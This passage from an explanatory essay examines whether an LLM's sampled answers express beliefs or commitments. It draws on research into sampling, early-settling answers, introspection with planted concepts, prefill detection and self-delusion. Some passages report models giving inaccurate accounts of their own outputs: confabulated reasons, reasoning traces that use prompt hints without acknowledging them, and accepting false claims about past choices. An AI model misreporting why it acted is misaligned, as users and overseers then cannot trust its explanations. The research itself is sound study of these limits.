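He then had an external random process, with no information about the log, pick "yes" or "no" instead of the model. The process picked the false answer about 53% of the time, although the models favoured the true one in most cases. Someone who read only the transcripts would have found confident false statements in both experiments and could not have told that a random process had picked the answers in one of them.

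The model's "no" about the bridge is an answer of this kind. "Yes" was more probable, but "no" had a probability of 0.4, too high for any usual top-p setting to exclude it. A user who concludes that the model "thinks" the bridge is younger has mistaken the result of a random draw for the model's preference. It would be just as wrong to attribute every false answer to chance, since models sometimes give a false answer the highest probability because they have got the fact wrong.

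### Answers that settle before they are written

However, several groups reported in 2026 that an answer can become fixed inside a model well before it appears in the text.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct small tasks, such as deciding whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write several lines before the verdict. At every token before the verdict, they calculated the log-odds of "yes" against "no". They counted an answer as settled once the log-odds favoured the eventual verdict by at least 2 (a probability of about 0.88) and did not later switch to the other answer. In their main tests, answers settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict. In eight runs the model settled early on a false answer, so the measure tracks the verdict the model will give, whether or not it is correct.

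Longer reasoning shows a similar pattern, at least on easy questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large models that reason in text before answering. They trained a probe, a small separate program, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations. On questions that mostly require recall, the probe could often predict the answer near the start of the reasoning, long before another language model could predict it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probe began close to chance and improved only as the reasoning went on. The later text seems to be partly for show on the recall questions, while on the science questions the model needs it to reach an answer.

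A probe may pick up information that the model never uses. According to *Before the Choice* (2026), being able to decode a future choice does not show that the model actively formed the choice or that the choice influenced the response, because the probe may be using something recoverable from the prompt. Researchers have to intervene to show influence.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examines how two small reasoning models decide whether to call a tool, meaning an outside program such as a calculator. A probe accurately predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning. Shifting a model's activations towards the opposite decision changed what it did in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. An equally strong shift in an unrelated direction changed nothing. In one case, a user asked for a children's song when the only available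 tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it could not play music, but after the shift it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

This is better evidence that something like a decision was already there, although the user's request largely determines the choice. It is consistent with the secret-choice game, where Shkolnikov's hundred runs all had the same text. Two different requests can put the model into two different states, each leading to its own decision.

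The results are harder to interpret when the model samples its reasoning. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, sampling at a temperature of 0.7, move through a small maze with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced an immediate choice of direction. The preferred direction changed six times on average, then stayed the same from about halfway through the reasoning. When they transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the forced choice followed the transplanted text, whereas direct edits to the activations had much less effect. The choice settled long before the model wrote it down, but only after hundreds of randomly sampled tokens, and different samples might have led to a different choice.

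These papers often say that a model has "committed" to an answer, meaning that its preference has stopped changing. This is not commitment on any account that depends on other people, because nobody could rely on the verdict of Zhang and colleagues' model, or hold the model to it, twenty tokens before it appeared. An early-settled answer is more relevant to accounts that require a state of mind, because it at least exists before the words do. It may still not be a belief, and Zhang and colleagues expressly do not claim that it is.

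### Four candidates for what the model believes

If a model believes anything about the bridge, the belief might be the answer it drew, the answer it ranks highest, its whole distribution over answers, or some internal representation from which it computes the distribution. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for calling an internal representation a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

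- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it is consistent across logically related sentences and across rewordings of the same one.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in working out what to write.

They wrote these requirements for internal representations, but they are also a good way to compare the other candidates.

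The sampled answer does badly on coherence. In the bridge case, the model answers the same question in the same context "yes" six times in ten and "no" the other four, and it would be odd to credit it with a new belief each time. Asking the model how confident it is does not avoid the problem. Keeling and Street point out that the model samples its reported confidence too, so a model that reports 75% might have reported some other figure.

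Unlike a sampled answer, the most likely answer is the same every time a question is repeated. But the answer alone doesn't show how strongly the model favours it, and it can change with the wording, because models give answers different probabilities when the same question is phrased differently. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 when asked whether the bridge was complete before 1300, asking whether "it is true that" the bridge was complete before 1300 could make "no" the most likely answer.

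The whole distribution keeps more of the information than a single answer does. It also seems to be a lasting feature of the model, as far as many draws can show. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports tests that identified the source model, out of 94, at least 96% of the time from one-word answers to 25 questions on topics such as birds, desserts and gemstones. A single answer identified the model only 11% to 15% of the time. So "Marta" does reveal a little about the model that produced it.

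However, a tendency to produce certain words is not itself a degree of belief. Keeling and Street examine several ways to derive one from the other. The simplest takes the probability of the token "yes" as the model's confidence, but this ignores other affirmative answers, such as "sure" or "absolutely". Another method divides the total probability of affirmative words by the total for affirmative and negative words together, which excludes irrelevant tokens. It doesn't settle how to count "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the question. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "probably" 0.12, there is no obvious way to combine them into one number.

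Temperature and the sampling rule also pose a problem, because a model's beliefs should not change when an operator adjusts a setting. Keeling and Street answer that some settings are less arbitrary than others. At temperature 1, with no tokens removed, the draws follow the probabilities the model learned in training. This seems right for a model trained only to predict text. It is less convincing for a chat assistant, because post-training changes the probabilities to favour answers people rate highly, so a probability of 0.6 may partly reflect what pleases users. Keeling and Street find no account of why, even at the best settings, how often a model gives an answer should track its confidence in that answer.

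*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether attributing beliefs to a language model helps predict what it will do. It infers a single belief from a model's responses to many prompts, and concludes that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting highly capable models, at least in the settings it covers. This is a reason to infer a model's beliefs from the pattern across many answers instead of from any single one.

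Herrmann and Levinstein would rather look inside the model, because they doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs from its behaviour alone, and researchers can read and alter its internal states. Some evidence suggests that these states contain more than the model's answers show. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in games with hidden information, beliefs decoded from a model's activations were more accurate than the ones it stated. The evidence that such beliefs are coherent and uniform is weaker. Herrmann and Levinstein tested one probe that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true, with over 80% accuracy. When they added sentences containing "not", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, which showed that it had not been detecting truth. Other researchers found that models represent truth differently even for positive and negative statements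 about the same cities.

As a candidate, an internal representation would have the clear advantage that a model could hold it without remembering any conversation, because it would depend on the weights and the model would compute it again each time the question came up. In the bridge case, the model might have a lasting tendency to represent "complete before 1300" as true, while the "no" in the transcript pushed it the other way for the rest of the chat. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for such temporary updates and leave open how stable a model's beliefs have to be over time. If beliefs work this way, it would be misleading to say either that the model has no lasting beliefs or that its last answer expresses one.

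I think the model's internal representation is in principle the best candidate for what it believes or chooses, and its distribution over answers is the best one a user can access in practice. A sampled answer is evidence about both, and the strength of that evidence depends on the probability the model gave that answer.

### A probability of 0.99 and a probability of 0.6

The table gives the chance that a model samples the wrong one of two answers when the right answer has a probability of 0.6 or 0.99 at temperature 1.

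| Sampling rule | Wrong when the right answer has 0.6 | Wrong when the right answer has 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 45% | 9% |
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 1% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 31% | 0.01% |
| Temperature 1, top-p at 0.95 | 40% | never |
| Temperature 0 | never | never |

When one answer has a probability of 0.99, it makes little difference which of the first three candidates we call the belief. The sampled answer is nearly always the likeliest one, and the distribution is concentrated almost entirely on it. A wrong answer is then like a slip of the tongue, which we do not normally treat as showing what a person believes.

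If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, its sampled answer can differ from its most probable one, so unlike a person's answer, it may not show which side the model leans to. Someone who is 60% confident that the bridge was complete before 1300, and who has to answer "yes" or "no", will say "yes" every time. A model that samples at temperature 1 will say a flat "no" in about four conversations out of ten.

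A user can't tell from one answer whether the model would almost always give that answer or would often give a different one. Suppose she knows that the probability of "yes" is either 0.99 or 0.6 and considers both equally likely. After a single "yes", 0.99 is only 1.65 times as likely as 0.6, since 0.99/0.6 = 1.65. After ten out of ten in separate conversations, it is about 150 times as likely. If she asks all ten times in the same conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of its input, and it may repeat "yes" only because of them.

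When a model reasons before answering, the figures of 0.6 across complete runs and 0.99 at the end of a single run can both be correct. A user who saw the model's probabilities just before a "no" would see 0.99 for "no", even though most runs end the other way. The 0.99 depends partly on the reasoning the model happened to sample in that run. The 0.6 depends only on the model and the question, so it seems closer to what people mean when they ask what the model believes about the bridge.

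Temperature 0 would make the model behave more like the person who always says "yes". Its answer would then reliably show which option ranks highest, which a sampled answer cannot guarantee. But, as Shkolnikov notes, taking the highest-scoring token only applies a fixed rule to the scores and adds no further act of choice inside the model. In the arbitrary case, the user would get "Marta" in every run, but only because "Marta" scored slightly higher.

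A fixed rule does not make a model's answers stable over a conversation either. GPT-4o's reported target changed on 43% of turns even though it was running at temperature 0. Temperature 0 also hides the probability of "yes", which is what a user of the bridge answer most needs to know, because the model answers "yes" every time whether that probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

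## Whether a model can know why it said something

If the user asks why the model said "no" about the bridge, it will usually give a reason, perhaps that the arches look too late in style. One argument against treating such answers as commitments is that the model cannot know whether this was its reason, because it reads its earlier words much as it would read anyone else's. Whether that is right depends on what remains of the calculation that led to the answer. The model has the text of the conversation, which anyone can read, and it may also be able to consult the internal states it computed at earlier positions. But it could still describe those states wrongly, so being able to consult them would not guarantee a true account of what caused the answer.

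### What the earlier states can hold

When a model processes a token, it can use the keys and values of earlier tokens. Just before the answer about the bridge, "yes" was more probable than "no", and the states at that position may encode this, along with traces of whatever favoured each answer, such as a weakly recalled building date. The transcript contains only "no", but when the user asks for a reason, the model could in principle use those earlier states to detect that "yes" had been more probable.

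A service can rebuild these states from the text only with the model's weights. A person reading the chat cannot work them out from the words, and a different model that takes over the conversation will compute its own states, which may not show any leaning towards "yes".

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing your own mental states that is not available to other people. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without observing your behaviour, while others have to infer it from your face or what you tell them. A model that could report its leaning towards "yes" would have a similar advantage over a user who sees only the chat.

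But none of these states records the random draw. The software picked "no" after the model had computed its probabilities, and the model never receives the random number that determined the choice. At most, it could truthfully report that "yes" was more probable and that the software picked "no" by chance.

The same goes for temperature, which the operator applies after the model has computed its scores. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Song and colleagues found that models predict their own temperature no better than other models' temperatures. A model that has just written a "factual" sentence generally reports a low temperature, so it may be guessing from the kind of sentence it wrote.

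Written reasoning helps somewhat, because the sampled steps become part of the text, but it is still not a dependable record of what caused the output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers put hints about the answer into the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

### A word the model did not choose

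In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in October 2025), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey tested whether models consult their earlier states when they judge their own words. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, then wrote a random word, such as "bread", into the model's turn. In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The models typically, and correctly, called it an accident.

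In another version, Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal states. He recorded how the activations change when the word "bread" is the topic, then added that change while the model processed the sentence, before the inserted word. The text stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often and more often claimed to have meant it.

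He ran this on 50 random pairs of sentences and words. As one control, he planted the concept of a different word, to check that the effect depended on a match and not just on the disturbance. As another, he planted the right concept only while the model was processing his question about the word, and this had no similar effect. He also tested whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the planted concept had overwritten it. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, though many other Claude models showed it to some degree.

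So the model seems to judge its earlier word by comparing it with a representation of what it was about to say, not from the visible words alone. Yet its answer in the altered version is false, since Lindsey, not the model, typed "bread". The model also made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. In one example the explanation was plausible enough for the model to assert it confidently, and in another it was so odd that the model backed away from it. The model's access to an earlier state is part of the reason it gave a wrong account of what happened.

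Lindsey also told the models that he might plant a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time, at the most favourable layer and strength. When he planted nothing, the Claude models available to the public raised no false alarms in 100 trials. He calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent" and says failures remain the norm. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, which may do better, but Lindsey found no strong link between general ability and success on this task outside the top two models.

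### How models treat their own text

A model can also react to its own writing without anyone asking it to. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models are about the next token while they read different texts. Their measure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. Entropy is zero when one token is certain. It is about 0.67 for two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and about 0.06 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

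After post-training, models had three to four times lower entropy on text they had produced themselves than on other text. Part of this gap comes from the format, because entropy is also lower in the assistant's turn of a chat than elsewhere. G. and Lindsey therefore had five models answer the same twenty questions, then measured each model's entropy on all the answers in the same format. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The gap between its own answers and the others' was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 in those with about 70 billion. A model without post-training had nearly the same entropy on its own text as on other text.

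This effect need not involve any memory of having written the text. A model mostly samples words that it considers likely, so its own text contains few surprises for it. G. and Lindsey found an internal representation of how surprising the latest token was. Shifting the activations towards "surprising" made the model less certain about what came next, and shifting them the other way made it more certain. Low surprise therefore explains at least part of the effect, so an answer by someone else that the model found equally predictable might make it nearly as certain.

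They also found that a model had often settled on a topic before writing its first word. They used eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled fifty answers to each. For every request, the post-trained model returned to the same topic much more often than the model without post-training did. They then forced the answer to begin with a topic they had chosen, such as "Haggis is". The post-trained model was less certain over the rest of the answer than when the user had asked about haggis directly. As in the secret-choice game, all runs with the same text share this tendency, but it gives the model something to compare its answer with afterwards.

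Another experiment shows a model making this comparison. Llama-3.1-70B answered a request and then had to report whether someone had inserted the beginning of its answer. G. and Lindsey replaced the stored keys and values for the user's request with those from a related request, leaving the answer unchanged. After the model freely chose a food, for example, keys and values from a request about haggis could make it report that its opening had been inserted. The replacement caused this error in all eight topics, but only when made at the right moment. Conversely, in five topics the model had correctly flagged inserted openings, with probabilities between 0.56 and 0.99. Substituting keys and values that matched the inserted topic lowered the probability to below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth.

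The replacement worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. So the model seems to look back at the request when it has to report, instead of keeping a running record of which words are its own. They also split the replacement into two parts, one representing surprise and entropy and the other containing everything else. Replacing only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while replacing only the second reproduced the full effect. The mechanism that makes a model more certain on its own text therefore differs from the one it uses to report an insertion. A model might continue an inserted passage as confidently as its own and still identify it correctly when asked.

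Wang, Mahajan and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, detected 9% to 35% of inserted answers that opposed its preferences and never flagged a genuine answer as inserted.

No model, however good, could detect every insertion from the transcript. If a developer types "no" as the model's answer about the bridge, the transcript is identical to one in which the model sampled "no" itself, so the model is exactly as likely to say that it meant the answer. "Bread" stands out because the model would hardly ever have said it, whereas "no" had a probability of 0.4. These mechanisms detect words that the model was unlikely to produce, so they can also lead it to disown an answer it really did sample, if that answer had a probability of, say, 0.01.

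### Noticing a disturbance and guessing its content

To give a reason, a model has to recover the content of an earlier state, such as the date that supported "no". Experiments with planted concepts test this ability more directly, because the researchers know what they planted.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, planted a concept in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the first exchange of a chat. Because they had fixed the words of that exchange in advance and removed the concept before asking about it, any trace could reach the later turn only through the stored keys and values. By default the model almost always denied noticing anything, and planting the concept raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. After the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability was 0.8%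 without a planted concept and 39.9% with one.

This is the best evidence that earlier states can carry usable information that the words lack, since the words hadn't changed. The result is fragile, though. The same document reduced the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Planting a concept also shifted the Qwen model's answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, so part of the effect may be a general loss of certainty.

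The model could also recover some of the content. When it had to pick the planted concept from a list of nine, its late layers favoured the right answer 99.9% of the time for "programming" in the most successful setup, but never for "cats" or "bread".

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect a disturbance without identifying it. They planted 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. Qwen3-235B reported a planted thought 53.9% of the time at the best layer, but named the right concept no more than 13.9% of the time at any layer. In 80 trials without a planted concept, neither model reported one. Of Qwen3-235B's wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple", whatever concept had been planted. If the model had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have been related to the right answer.

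The timing of the guesses supports their view. Correct guesses often came considerably later than wrong ones, which came about twelve words into the reply. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped planting the concept before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often as before but mentioned it much less. A planted concept makes a model more likely to talk about it, so many of the correct answers probably come from that effect and not from looking back. On their reading, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' list test shows that the information persists in the stored states, but not that the mechanism that detects a disturbance can read it.

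Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, reached a compatible result by tracing the computation inside Gemma 3 27B. The model used largely different mechanisms, in different layers, to notice a planted concept and to name it. They also found that refusing to talk about inner states hides some of what the model can detect. When they removed the direction in its activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A model's statement that it notices nothing is therefore weak evidence that it has no access to its inner states.

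A model that notices a planted thought may only be detecting that something is unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that altered only the prompt, telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. The two open models that had best reproduced Lindsey's result often reported these as planted thoughts too, and they still could not tell the two kinds of trial apart when given a separate option for a manipulated prompt. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found that a disturbance is easy to locate even in an untrained network. When they disturbed one of nine sentences, a simple classifier reading a later position picked out the right one 37% of the time, against about 11% by chance. A model can thus learn to report where a disturbance occurred without any general ability to inspect its own calculations.

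Singh and colleagues count a report as introspective only if the model represents the states it reports as its own, which is a higher standard than accuracy. A model that labels a film review as angry uses its internal states, but nobody would say it is reflecting on them. This standard may be stricter than necessary for a user who wants to know why the model said "no". She needs the reported reason to be the one that affected the answer, whether or not the model represents it as its own. That still requires the content of the report to be correct, and the models in these experiments did worst on content.

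Models may know more about their general tendencies than about why they gave a particular answer. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, or how they tend to respond. In an earlier experiment, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and it predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on that behaviour. Such knowledge could help a model say truthfully that it usually answers "yes" about the bridge, but it would not explain why the model answered "no" this time.

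### What a summary loses

All the access described so far requires the original text. If a new conversation starts from a summary such as "The user asked about a bridge, and the assistant said it was not complete before 1300", the model computes states for the summary instead. Suppose the old conversation included a guidebook page that pushed the model towards "no", and the summary leaves it out. The model can still work out what it thinks about the bridge now, because its weights have not changed, but it cannot tell from the summary how the guidebook influenced its earlier answer.

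| What the model receives | States from before the answer | Record of the random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, same model | can rebuild them | none |
| Full transcript, different model | computes its own instead | none |
| Summary, same model | cannot rebuild them | none |

A related experiment suggests how much models rely on reasons they can read. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked fifteen models to choose the better of two replies, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. When the model's written reasons were in the transcript, nine of the fifteen accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. When the model had given only the letter of its choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also became significantly more likely to accept the claim. Six models detected the false claim nearly every time, with or without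 written reasons.

DeepSeek-R1 still had the letter it had chosen and the two replies in the transcript, so it could have checked the claim or compared the replies again. A model may not use earlier text, or the states that go with it, even when it has access to them. Wu also found that models were more likely to accept the false claim if their original preference had been weak. An answer sampled from probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would reflect a weak preference, so a model that receives only "no" may be easy to persuade that it said "yes" for good reasons.

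### How people explain their choices

People are often wrong about their own reasons too. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position, and they described differences between the stockings instead. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false explanation without intending to deceive. Petter Johansson and colleagues later let people choose between photographs of faces and secretly swapped the photographs. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they confidently justified choices they had never made. Wu repeated the trick with fifty people comparing AI-written replies, and they caught 9% of the swaps.

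Lederman and Mahowald compare their models to Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, since both seem to notice something about their own processing and then fill in the content with a plausible guess. But the people who preferred the right-hand pair of stockings acted on a real tendency of their own, even though they misdescribed it. A model may justify a "no" when it was more likely to say "yes", because its explanation follows whichever answer was sampled, as in Shkolnikov's secret-choice game.

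When the same model still has the full transcript, it can sometimes use its earlier states to judge whether an answer fits what it was about to output. It therefore does not always process its earlier words just as it would a stranger's, though it comes much closer to doing so when only a summary remains. In either case, a user has little reason to trust the model's account of what caused a particular answer, and no later calculation can recover the random draw used to sample it.

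This weakens the idea of commitment less than it might seem to, because "Why did you say that?" can be a request for causes or for grounds. A historian can defend her claim about the bridge by citing the toll record, even if she has forgotten what first convinced her. A model can also look for evidence that the bridge was unfinished in 1300, and the user can check that evidence without knowing whether it influenced the original "no". If the model finds none, it can withdraw the answer.

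## Whether treating past answers as binding amplifies chance errors

If a model withdraws an answer it cannot support, a bad draw does little lasting damage. If it stands by the answer, it may repeat an accident of sampling for the rest of the conversation. This is the main practical argument against treating sampled answers as binding, and it goes as follows:

1. The first answer is partly due to chance. In another conversation, the model might have answered "yes" about the bridge.
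2. If the first answer binds the model, later answers depend on it.
3. The chance in one draw therefore spreads to all the answers that follow.

There is good evidence that chance contributes to false answers. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that in 16% to 47% of false answers from 18 models, depending on the model, the right answer still had appreciable probability when the model settled on a wrong one. The claim that treating answers as binding makes later answers depend on earlier ones is less secure, because it assumes that a bound speaker has to repeat what she said. We will accept that assumption for now.

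"Amplifies" could mean that results vary more from one conversation to the next, that the average answer shifts, or that someone ends up more confident than the evidence warrants. An earlier answer can have one of these effects without the others.

### One draw repeated many times

Suppose a user asks nine times whether the bridge was complete before 1300 and goes with the majority. If she asks in nine separate conversations, the answers are independent, and each is right with probability 0.6. The majority is then right with probability

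$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{9-k}\approx 0.73$$

If the model instead repeats its first answer eight times, the majority is right only if the first answer was right, which has probability 0.6. The expected number of right answers is 5.4 in both cases, but repeated errors cannot cancel out. The user also loses a warning sign, because the repeated answers always agree. Nine independent answers would all agree only about 1% of the time, so she would almost certainly notice that the model was unsure.

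Voting helps only if each sample is more likely to be right than wrong. If the right answer had a probability of 0.4, a majority of nine samples would be right just 27% of the time, while keeping the first answer would be right 40% of the time. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that extra sampling can reduce random variation but not an error that all the samples share.

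Real conversations usually fall between independence and exact repetition. To measure the effect, count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A single draw then has variance $s^2 = 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. If every two of $n$ draws have correlation $r$, their sum has variance $ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get the average divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves

$$\frac{s^2\,(1+(n-1)r)}{n}$$

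For ten answers, this gives:

| Correlation | Variance of the average | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.024 | 0.15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.132 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 1 |

Asking more questions can't reduce the variance of the average below $rs^2$. At a correlation of $r = 0.5$, the average of a thousand answers varies about as much as the average of two independent ones.

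The correlation can also be negative. *Failure to Mix* (2025) had models answer "1" with a set probability and give two answers in one reply. When the probability was 49%, they almost never gave "1" first and almost always gave it second, so the overall share of "1"s was close to the target. When answers offset each other like this, that share varies less than it would if they were independent. But those prompts asked for a random mixture of answers, which a user asking about a bridge does not want.

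In a long task, the first error may also grow or shrink as later steps build on it. Cai and colleagues approximate this by assuming that each step multiplies the existing error by some factor and adds a little new error. After ten steps, a factor of 0.8 leaves about a tenth of the original error, while a factor of 1.2 makes it about six times as large. They offer this as a way of thinking about the problem and did not measure the factor in any model. It does show that an early mistake won't necessarily get worse just because later steps depend on it, since those steps may include checks that correct it.

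### Pólya's urn

Repeating an answer word for word is the extreme case. More mildly, each answer might make the same answer somewhat more likely next time. Mathematicians study this with Pólya's urn. Suppose an urn holds three "yes" balls and two "no" balls. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with another of the same kind, and then draws again.

The first draw is "yes" with probability 3/5, or 0.6. After a "yes" the urn holds four "yes" balls out of six, and after a "no" it holds three out of six. Before anyone has drawn, the probability that the second ball will be "yes" is therefore

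$$0.6\times\tfrac{4}{6}+0.4\times\tfrac{3}{6}=0.6$$

The same is true of the hundredth ball. But the share of "yes" balls settles near a different value in each run, and across runs these values follow a bell-like curve with density $12x^2(1-x)$. The area under the curve below one half is 0.3125, so "no" ends up as the more common answer in about 31% of runs, although "yes" was more likely at the start and the average over all runs is still 0.6. With independent draws, almost no long run would end that way.

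Mathematicians call a sequence of probabilities like this a martingale. Whatever has happened so far, the average of the possible next values equals the present value:

$$E[\theta_{n+1}\mid A_1,\dots,A_n]=\theta_n$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the probability of "yes" after the answers $A_1$ to $A_n$. A rational person's confidence should have the same property. If she expects tomorrow's evidence to make her more confident on average, she should already be more confident today.

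The runs drift apart less when each new ball is a smaller fraction of the urn. An urn that starts with thirty "yes" balls and twenty "no" balls also has an expected share of 0.6, but only about 8% of its runs settle below one half. A model that gives one earlier answer little weight against everything else it has learned would resemble this larger urn. Reinforcement can also be stronger than in Pólya's rule. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes a model of a recommendation system in which all clicks eventually go to one item if reinforcement grows faster than an item's share of clicks.

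The urn's probabilities are also exactly the predictions of a statistician who watches tosses of a coin of unknown bias and starts out thinking it somewhat more likely to favour "yes". She is right to let early tosses change her predictions, because each one is evidence about the coin's bias. A model is right to do the same with its own answers only if those answers are evidence about the bridge.

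### A guess mistaken for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, examines what happens when a program that learned by watching experts starts to act for itself. In its simplest example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The program sees many such games but is never told what the expert knew.

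As a spectator, the program can safely infer a lot from the expert's choice. Write $\Theta$ for the box with the prize and $A$ for the box that the expert opens. When the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\Theta=1\mid A=1)=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+0\times\frac12}=1$$

The program then has to play with no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it applies the same formula to this pick as it did to the expert's, it calculates that the prize is certainly in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have calculated the same for box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

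The error comes from the fraction's first terms, 1 and 0. They are the probabilities that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were there or in the other box. The program's random pick has the same probability, $q$, wherever the prize is. In causal theory, a choice that someone makes from outside the system, without being influenced by the hidden facts, is an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(A=1)$. The calculation becomes

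$$P(\Theta=1\mid \mathrm{do}(A=1))=\frac{q\times\frac12}{q\times\frac12+q\times\frac12}=\frac12$$

The pick gives the program no information about the prize, so the program should still assign a probability of one half to a frog. Opening the box can provide information because its contents, unlike the pick, depend on the hidden facts.

The deluded program still satisfies the martingale property. Its probability for box 1 starts at one half and goes to 1 or 0 equally often, so the average stays at one half. Coherence in this sense therefore doesn't prevent a program from becoming certain for no reason.

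In a longer game, such errors can resist correction. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Ortega and colleagues had a program imitate the expert for twenty rounds, but the program didn't know which machine was best. When it treated its own plays as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one of those runs, it played machine 3 nineteen times despite winning only five of the twenty rounds. When it treated its plays as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

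Losing did not help because the program counted its own plays as the expert's. The expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best one (0.6 against 0.1), and a loss on that machine is a third as likely (0.25 against 0.75). Each losing round therefore multiplied the program's odds that the machine was best by 6 × 1/3 = 2. If it counted only the outcome, the odds would correctly fall to a third.

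### From boxes to text

People often write with knowledge that does not appear on the page. Someone who writes that a bridge was unfinished in 1300 has usually read it somewhere, so a model trained on such text learns that what follows a statement tends to agree with it. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model can therefore mistakenly treat its own text as evidence, as if an informed person had written it. In their example, a fast-food assistant goes back to announcing cheeseburgers after a customer has told it the menu is tacos.

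Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give a more realistic example in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. A model that does not know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". The name then becomes part of the model's input, and a person who wrote that name would probably have known who the author was. The model may therefore treat Maxwell's authorship as a fact in the rest of its answer.

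The bridge example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose the model assigns a 40% probability to the bridge having been unfinished, and informed writers say "unfinished" 95% of the time when it was and 5% of the time when it wasn't. If the model treats its own sampled "no" as if such a writer had written it, the odds rise from 0.67 to 0.67 × 19 ≈ 12.7, a probability of about 93%. If it treats the "no" as its own guess, the probability stays at 40%.

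Douglas and colleagues tested the idea with a padlock that has fifteen switches. The correct settings for the first ten switches were the same in every game, while those for the last five were random each time. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on games by players who knew the whole code. It learned that the lock opens once a player has set the last five switches. When it played by itself, it could only guess those five, but it still predicted success. Their measure of delusion, the gap between the predicted and actual chance that the lock would open, was 1.3863. After further training on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures, this fell to 0.1773. The transformer estimated its chances more accurately, but it opened the lock about as often as before (17% of the time, compared to 16%).

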